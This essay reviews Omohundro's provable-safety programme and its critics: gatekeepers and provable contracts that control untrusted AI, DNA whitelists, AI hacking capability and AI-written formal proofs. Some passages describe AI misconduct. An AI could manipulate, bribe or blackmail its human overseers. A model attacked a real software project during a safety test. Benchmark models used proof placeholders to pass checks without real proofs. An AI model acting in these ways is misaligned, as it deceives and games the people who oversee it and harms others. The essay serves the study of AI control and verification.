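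Dickson argued that proofs about harmful DNA would be harder still, because predicting the effect of a new virus precisely would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. He accepted that AI would help to find proofs, but saw little sign that it would soon supply the missing models and measurements. He also asked how buyers could know that their machine is the one described in the proof.

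Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions. He argued that engineers already work with layers of models. In a chip, the digital circuit rests on a physical layout, which rests on the physics of the materials, and design rules keep problems in one layer from reaching the next. Engineers can also choose designs that are easy to verify, and often bound what a system does without simulating it.

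One of his examples is a weight on a spring. If nothing adds or removes energy, its total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² stays constant, where m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from rest. The first term can't be negative, so ½kx² ≤ E, and x can never exceed √(2E/k). Finding this limit doesn't require calculating the weight's path. With 1 joule of energy and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the weight always stays within 10 centimetres of rest.

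But an attacker can push the weight. If the adversary model allows the attacker to add 3 joules, the limit rises to 20 centimetres, and if it sets no maximum on the added energy, there is no limit. Omohundro recognised this problem, pointing out that someone who tampers with the manufacture of steel beams can invalidate a mechanical engineer's calculations. He concluded that the models must include attacks on their own assumptions.

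He believed they could because physicists know the relevant laws. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that known physics covers everyday phenomena at energies below 10^11 electron volts. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electron volts. A commenter on Dickson's post objected that engineers can't derive most of their models from those laws, just as someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not work out the details of how it freezes under pressure. Omohundro himself wrote that engineering models combine physics with experimental tests, so some of the numbers in any proof about a device will be measurements.

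Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody should build superintelligent AI, used Rowhammer for the opposite purpose. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, gives it as an example of a proof that holds for ideal transistors and fails for real ones. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky added that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe even in principle. Much of this doesn't apply to Omohundro, who isn't trying to prove that an AI is good, but the point about transistors does. His answer is to extend the model down to the layer that failed. This deals with Rowhammer once somebody has discovered it, but gives much less protection against similar effects that nobody has discovered yet.

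I think Dickson is right that a proof about a physical device depends on estimates. Much of Omohundro's case still holds, because an attacker who can only send data over a network has to go through the software, and a model of software can be nearly exact.

### Who the attacker is

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, doubted that anyone could define the attackers in time. Commenting on the August plan, he wrote that cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and later find that the proof or their definition of "secure" was wrong. He added that they had needed decades to refine concepts that seemed much simpler than the ones Omohundro wanted. He asked whether any experts in formal methods thought it feasible to define classes of AI-driven attacks in the near future.

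Omohundro had already said that defining these classes was part of the work people should start immediately. Some classes are easy to define. "The attacker may send any message to this program" completely describes one kind of attack. "The attacker may say anything to the program's owner" is just as easy to write down, but no one knows how to prove that the owner won't be fooled. Dai's example was an AI that uses a false but convincing argument to make someone give up their goals. The AI would succeed without violating that person's property rights.

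Dai also complained that proving a voting system was implemented correctly would do nothing about AI-designed bioweapons, and that the plan therefore could not replace a pause in AI development. Omohundro answered that the modest projects were a first stage. He had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but he expected any pause to be short and wanted people to use the time to build provable infrastructure.

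Another commenter on Dickson's post pointed out that engineers can prove that a program resists attack, or that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, but that proving it will never harm any other system is far harder. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a distant database server, and the proof would have to account for that bug. This difficulty supports Omohundro's emphasis on securing the targets, since the server's owner can prove properties of the server without knowing who will contact it. But every important target then needs its own proof.

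### The bet on an unpickable lock

One of the 14 proposed projects was a mechanical lock that could be proved impossible to pick. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library and had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, called it "a beautifully compact crux" for the whole approach. He offered to bet that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. Omohundro declined, saying he was arguing that the projects should happen, not that they would.

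Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a public, formally verified lock design that allows at least a thousand different keys, and at least three locks that match it. If such a lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it, and Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail.

At those odds, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is 1 in 11, or about 9%. He later put his chance below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant physical project to start within six months and none had. He did not concede. In early December 2026, the first deadline was still a few weeks away.

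If no lock appears, that will be better evidence of how many people are working on such projects than of whether the proof is possible. A commenter raised the harder question of whether a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts would count as a pick. Omohundro replied that it depends on the adversary model, and that he would like designs that resist this device too. Whoever builds the lock will have to define picking before proving that the lock can't be picked.

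### Gatekeepers and the DNA whitelist

Hatfield-Dodds also gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In it, he questioned whether models match the world and argued that even a small modern neural network is far too large to verify. He said that proving synthesised DNA is safe for humans, as the 2023 paper requires, would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

In January 2025, Omohundro replied that he had never proposed a machine that determines which DNA is safe. He answered both objections with the idea of a *gatekeeper*, a checker placed between an AI and the systems it acts on, which allows only actions proved to meet the rules. He had presented the idea in a 2024 talk at the Virtual AI Safety Unconference (VAISU). The AI can remain a black box because the gatekeeper examines only its output.

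For a DNA synthesiser, the rule would be a whitelist of permitted sequences. When an AI or a person requests a sequence, the gatekeeper checks the list, and the machine makes the sequence only if it is listed. Engineers would have to prove that no request and no tampering within the adversary model can bypass this check, but the proof would not require any biology.

The whitelist would still depend on people's judgment about biology. Omohundro suggested that a biosafety board could write it, but if the board approves a dangerous sequence, the machine will make it, and the proof will still be valid. There are about 10^60 possible DNA sequences of just 100 letters, so any list would leave out almost all of them, including some that researchers need. Hatfield-Dodds had challenged supporters to block dangerous work in a biology lab without also blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist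 who studies ways to spread genetic changes through wild populations. A whitelist makes it easy to block dangerous work, but the board would have to make sure that it didn't also block research like Esvelt's. The board would also have to consider whether someone could join several permitted fragments into a forbidden sequence.

The 2023 paper asked for proof that designs were safe for humans, which nobody can predict. The whitelist improves on this by using a rule that a machine can check, but the guarantee now covers only compliance with the list, not safety.

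Omohundro also said that critics had his main claim backwards, which was that systems without proofs are dangerous, not that proof makes safety easy. In another comment, he accepted that engineers would probably have to combine proven components in unproven ways for some time, though he regarded every unproven part as a potential vulnerability.

Hatfield-Dodds's last objection was that people can easily turn an AI that only answers questions into one that acts, by repeatedly asking it what to do next and following its answers. Omohundro treated this as a reason for gatekeepers. He wrote that governments might be able to regulate AI that needs a trillion-dollar data centre, but recent results suggested that models small enough for a phone might also become capable of harm. In that case, the protection would have to be in the systems those models attack.

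## AI attackers, verified software and his proposal for regulation (2025 to December 2026)

In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro (2025) applied his argument about attackers to the law. If a product harms someone, the victim can sue its maker, which gives companies a financial reason to make their products safer. Omohundro considers such liability slow and unpredictable but workable for today's AI. He expects it to fail for AGI, which he thinks companies will probably develop by 2030.

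Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and shuts them down. To win a lawsuit, the hospital has to show what happened and whose agent did it. But an agent that can get past the hospital's security can also erase the logs. The agent may be a modified copy of a model that anyone can download. Meta had reported more than a billion downloads of its open Llama models, which people can modify on an ordinary graphics card. Without logs or a known owner, the hospital has nobody to sue, and an attacker who expects this has no reason to fear liability.

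This argument is convincing about attackers but less so about everyone else involved. The company that sold the hospital insecure software is easy to find, and making it pay damages would give it a reason to produce the proofs Omohundro wants.

### From records of origin to provable contracts

Omohundro's first remedy is a reliable record of where each model and each piece of AI-generated content came from. Sony makes cameras that cryptographically sign pictures so that anyone can detect later changes. Cloud companies could similarly sign a hash of each model built on their servers (a hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does). Social media sites and drone makers could then refuse any model without a valid record. People could still run unrecorded models at home, but Omohundro reasons that most harm comes from a model's actions in the world, which the checks would block.

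A record like this mainly helps a court after the damage is done. To prevent harm, he returns to provable contracts, which carry out an action only if a proof shows that it meets the rules.

Many governments would prefer to keep "humans in the loop", with a person approving what the AI does. Omohundro thinks people are too slow for this and can take in too little information, and that an AI could manipulate, bribe or blackmail them. He proposes "Humans-Define-the-Loop" instead, in which people write the rules in advance and a machine applies them to every action. For example, people can spend months agreeing on a limit to how much electricity an AI may buy. A contract can then check every trade against that limit, even if the AI makes a thousand trades a second, which is too many for anyone to review.

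The essay ends with what these contracts could do. One contract can bind many parties, so it could run an auction or an election among AIs and people. As in the 2023 paper, it can run on secure hardware or on a blockchain, where no single computer has to be trustworthy. Suppliers can compress a long proof into a short certificate, and "zero-knowledge" methods let them do this without revealing their secrets. A government could then accept an answer from an untrusted AI in an untrusted country, because it would only need to check the certificate.

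A blockchain can prevent a transfer of money, but it can't stop a DNA synthesiser whose owner has rewired it to run without permission. Omohundro accepts that the hardware that checks and uses the results has to be secure. His provable contracts therefore share a weakness with liability. Both fail if attackers can break into the computers they depend on, whether those computers enforce the contracts or hold the evidence for a liability claim. The contracts are better than liability only if proof can secure real systems soon enough to matter.

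Someone also has to write the rules, and Omohundro wants AI to do it by translating existing manuals and textbooks into formal language, which researchers call *autoformalization*. He reports that the formal version is typically 4 to 10 times as long. A 500-page safety manual would become 2,000 to 5,000 pages, and people who don't trust the AI's translation would have to check them.

### The $71 trillion figure

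Omohundro writes that the lack of security proofs has cost humanity more than $71 trillion, but he doesn't explain the calculation. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry consortium's estimate that poor-quality software cost the United States $2.41 trillion in 2022, including $1.56 trillion from software failures. At the 2022 rates, $71 trillion equals about 29 years of the total US cost, or 45 years of the cost of failures alone.

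So the number is plausible as the total cost of bad software over several decades, but much less plausible as the cost of missing security proofs. These estimates include accidents as well as attacks, and proofs would have been expensive and would not have prevented all the losses.

A LessWrong listing from 23 February 2026 only links to a recording of "Provable AI Safety", a seminar that Omohundro gave in May 2024, so it is not a more recent statement of his views. The seminar's announcement calls the approach promising and says it "will require many new ideas", but contains no forecast that the events of 2026 could test.

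### What AI attackers could do by 2026

Omohundro cited *CyberGym* (2025) as evidence that attackers were improving. In this benchmark, Zhun Wang, Tianneng Shi and colleagues at Berkeley gave AI agents the code of large open-source projects and a description of a flaw that developers had since fixed, and asked them to write an input that triggered it. An attempt succeeded only if the input crashed the version before the fix but not the version after it. Across 1,507 flaws in 188 projects, the best agent in the first results succeeded about 12% of the time. The agents also found 15 zero-days in the latest versions of the software.

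A crash is usually only the start of an attack, since the attacker still has to turn it into a working exploit. This was the part that changed most in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to the podcast *Anthropic’s Mythos Has Changed Cybersecurity Forever. What Now?*

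The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. A count of thousands of flaws doesn't establish that gain, because the number a model finds depends partly on how long someone leaves it searching.

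Omohundro had predicted that AI would get better at both. The evidence for exploitation is strong, and exploitation alone is enough to cause trouble because many organisations take months to fix publicly known flaws. He and Goldhaber had also doubted that anyone could stop such tools from spreading. According to the same podcast, within weeks of the announcement Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, and OpenAI said it had a model almost as capable.

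In July 2026, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The incident supports Omohundro's view that security shouldn't depend on models behaving well.

### Theorems and programs

In 2024, Omohundro expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level within about two years. If anything, progress was faster than he expected. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder (2026). In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The Xena Project (2026) found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

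Progress on software was harder to measure. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), including Tegmark, tested whether AI could write a program from a formal specification and prove it correct, which they call "vericoding". One task is to write a program that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. If both lists contain only zeros and ones, the output must too, and its value must equal the sum. The model writes the program and the proof together. If the verifier rejects them, the model is given the error messages and tries again, usually up to five attempts in all.

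The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. Dafny and Verus rely on automatic solvers for much of the reasoning, while a Lean proof must include more of the steps. The three sets of tasks weren't identical, but *AlgoVeri* (2026) used matching specifications in all three languages and also found Dafny the easiest for AI to use.

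The researchers had to screen the answers for cheating, such as a placeholder that makes Lean accept a statement without a proof. They also found a handful of specifications that a trivial program could satisfy, a problem that no proof checker can detect.

Bursuc and colleagues also reported that AI's success rate on an easier task, adding the missing hints that Dafny needs to verify an existing program, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Tegmark repeated the 96% figure in his 2025 talk, but it overstates what one model could do. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the figure counts every task that at least one of the tested models solved, and that the best single model solved about 89%.

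Later systems did better on the harder task. In his essay, Omohundro cites VERINA, a Lean benchmark, and says performance on it was still too low to affect the software industry. *WybeCoder* (2026) raised the score on VERINA from 15% to 55% with a small computing budget, by combining automatic solvers with AI-written proofs.

*AxDafny* (2026) shows why a success rate can mislead. Its system produced verified programs for 75 of 100 easy programming problems and 52 of 100 medium ones. The researchers then translated these programs into Python and ran the tests that came with the original problems:

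| | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Verified programs | 75 | 52 |
| Passed the original tests | 32 | 6 |
| Ran out of time | 39 | 44 |
| Ran out of memory | 4 | 2 |

None of the failures in the table is a wrong answer. The proofs guaranteed correct results but not speed, and the translation into Python may have slowed some programs. This matters for security because attackers can easily disable a server that takes an hour to answer each request, even if its answers are correct.

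### Signal

By late 2026, AI was also proving properties of software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a proof covering everything a Linux process does while running one compiled program. Proofs about compiled code don't depend on the compiler being trustworthy, so they rule out the kind of hidden back door that Thompson described.

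The messaging app Signal became the best-known test. By October 2025 the verification company Cryspen had proved some properties of the core of Signal's new encryption code, but Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* described verification of the full codebase as "still some distance away". In April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation that develops Lean announced Signal Shot, a public project to verify both the Signal protocol and its Rust code. Under the plan in Tegmark's (2026) *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, participants would first verify the abstract protocol and the individual functions separately, then prove that the functions together carry out the protocol. People would write the specifications and AI agents could write the proofs.

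Google DeepMind was the first to do this for an important part of the code. On 10 November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) announced in *AlphaProof Code* that a team of AI agents had proved key security properties of Signal's main library, down to the machine instructions. These include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes private again some time after a theft. The work took four weeks, according to a Wired article that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*.

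The method closely resembles the one Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023. An agent drafts the specification with human guidance, other agents search for proofs, and Lean's small checker checks whether a proof establishes the specification people approved. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which people don't have to read.

People do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves, which is long enough to hide a serious omission. To look for one, DeepMind's researchers ran the system on older versions of Signal with known flaws. It identified the flaws and could not complete the proofs. The specification is therefore strict enough to exclude mistakes that Signal's programmers made, though it may still miss kinds of mistake that nobody has made yet.

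The proof also covers only part of the app. It concerns one-to-one messaging, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the researchers verified a small test program built on the library. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) says the exclusions include group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side-channel attacks, which work out a secret from something like timing or power use. The proof also wouldn't stop attackers from tricking Twilio's employees again, as they did in 2022.

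### Finding and fixing flaws instead

Anthropic first responded to Mythos with patching rather than proof. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything comparable. This approach works on existing code and doesn't require anyone to write a specification or rebuild anything.

How well it works depends on whether defenders and attackers find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the defenders find and fix 90. Attackers with a similar model might mostly find the same 90, which are already fixed. But if each flaw is equally easy to find and the attackers' search is just as good, they will find about nine of the ten that remain. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in a large program, so defenders can't tell which situation they are in. Even a successful search helps only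 users who install the fixes.

Anthropic later took a position much closer to Omohundro's. In its October paper on verification, it wrote that standard defences against cyberattacks "are no longer sufficient" and that people need ways to prove code free of bugs. The two approaches also complement each other, because a proof attempt that gets stuck often points to a flaw, as happened with several of the 123 libraries.

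Omohundro and Goldhaber had expected society to pay for provable infrastructure only after an AI-enabled disaster, but some funding came earlier. The British research funder ARIA opened a £20 million call for work on AI and formal methods in cybersecurity. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) justifies the call by pointing to the bugs AI models could already find. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes similar work on new cryptography for Windows and Azure. These efforts are tiny compared with the rebuilding Omohundro wants, so he may still be right that society would pay for all of it only after a disaster.

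### Sham job interviews

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record (2026) reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. After investigating, Binance said the hackers had spent months preparing, which included sham job interviews and hijacking one of the company's AI tools, according to Futurism (2026). The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post (2026) that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

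Tegmark and Omohundro had made cryptocurrency theft one of the first problems they wanted to solve with proofs, but they wrote mainly about verifying blockchains. Even a flawless blockchain would carry out a thief's transfer if it was signed with the right keys, just as verified login software would accept a stolen password.

A provable contract could still have reduced the loss. If secure hardware had enforced a hypothetical limit of $50 million leaving the exchange each day, stealing $6.3 billion would have taken 126 days. The limit would hold even if the recruiter deceived every employee, provided that none of them could raise it. But an exchange sometimes has to pay out far more than usual in a day, so someone must be able to raise the limit, and attackers would target that person with the next sham interview.

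### When the mathematics is an assumption

In 2024, Omohundro had warned that a proof's conclusions depend on any unproven assumptions it uses. Cryptography is the clearest case, because it relies on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, containing results that an internal Claude model had found. Lattice cryptography relies on problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers chose these problems because they seemed hard even for quantum computers. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes an attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on specially structured lattices in "quasi-polynomial" time.

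If the number of steps in an attack on a problem of size n grows like 2^n, a problem of size 1,000 takes about 10^301 steps. If it grows like n^(log₂ n), which is quasi-polynomial, the same problem takes about 10^30. That is still far too many to carry out, but the safety margin is much smaller, and later improvements could reduce it further.

A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the lattice standards the US government has adopted. They expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to cryptography designed to resist quantum computers.

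The results matter for Signal because its verified handshake combines an older elliptic-curve method with Kyber, the lattice scheme that became ML-KEM. An attacker has to break both. A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve part, leaving only the lattice scheme to protect the messages. If someone also broke that scheme, the messages would no longer be secret, even though Lean would still accept all 6.5 million lines of proof.

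In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch to the new cryptographic standards, The Record (2026) reported. They cited separate, unpublished discoveries about the older methods now in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

This is awkward for provable contracts, which would use digital signatures to decide who may do what. A DNA synthesiser might stay in a laboratory for twenty years, longer than anyone can guarantee that its signature scheme will stay secure. Its makers would need a way to replace the scheme if it failed, and they would have to protect the update process from attackers without relying only on the failed scheme.
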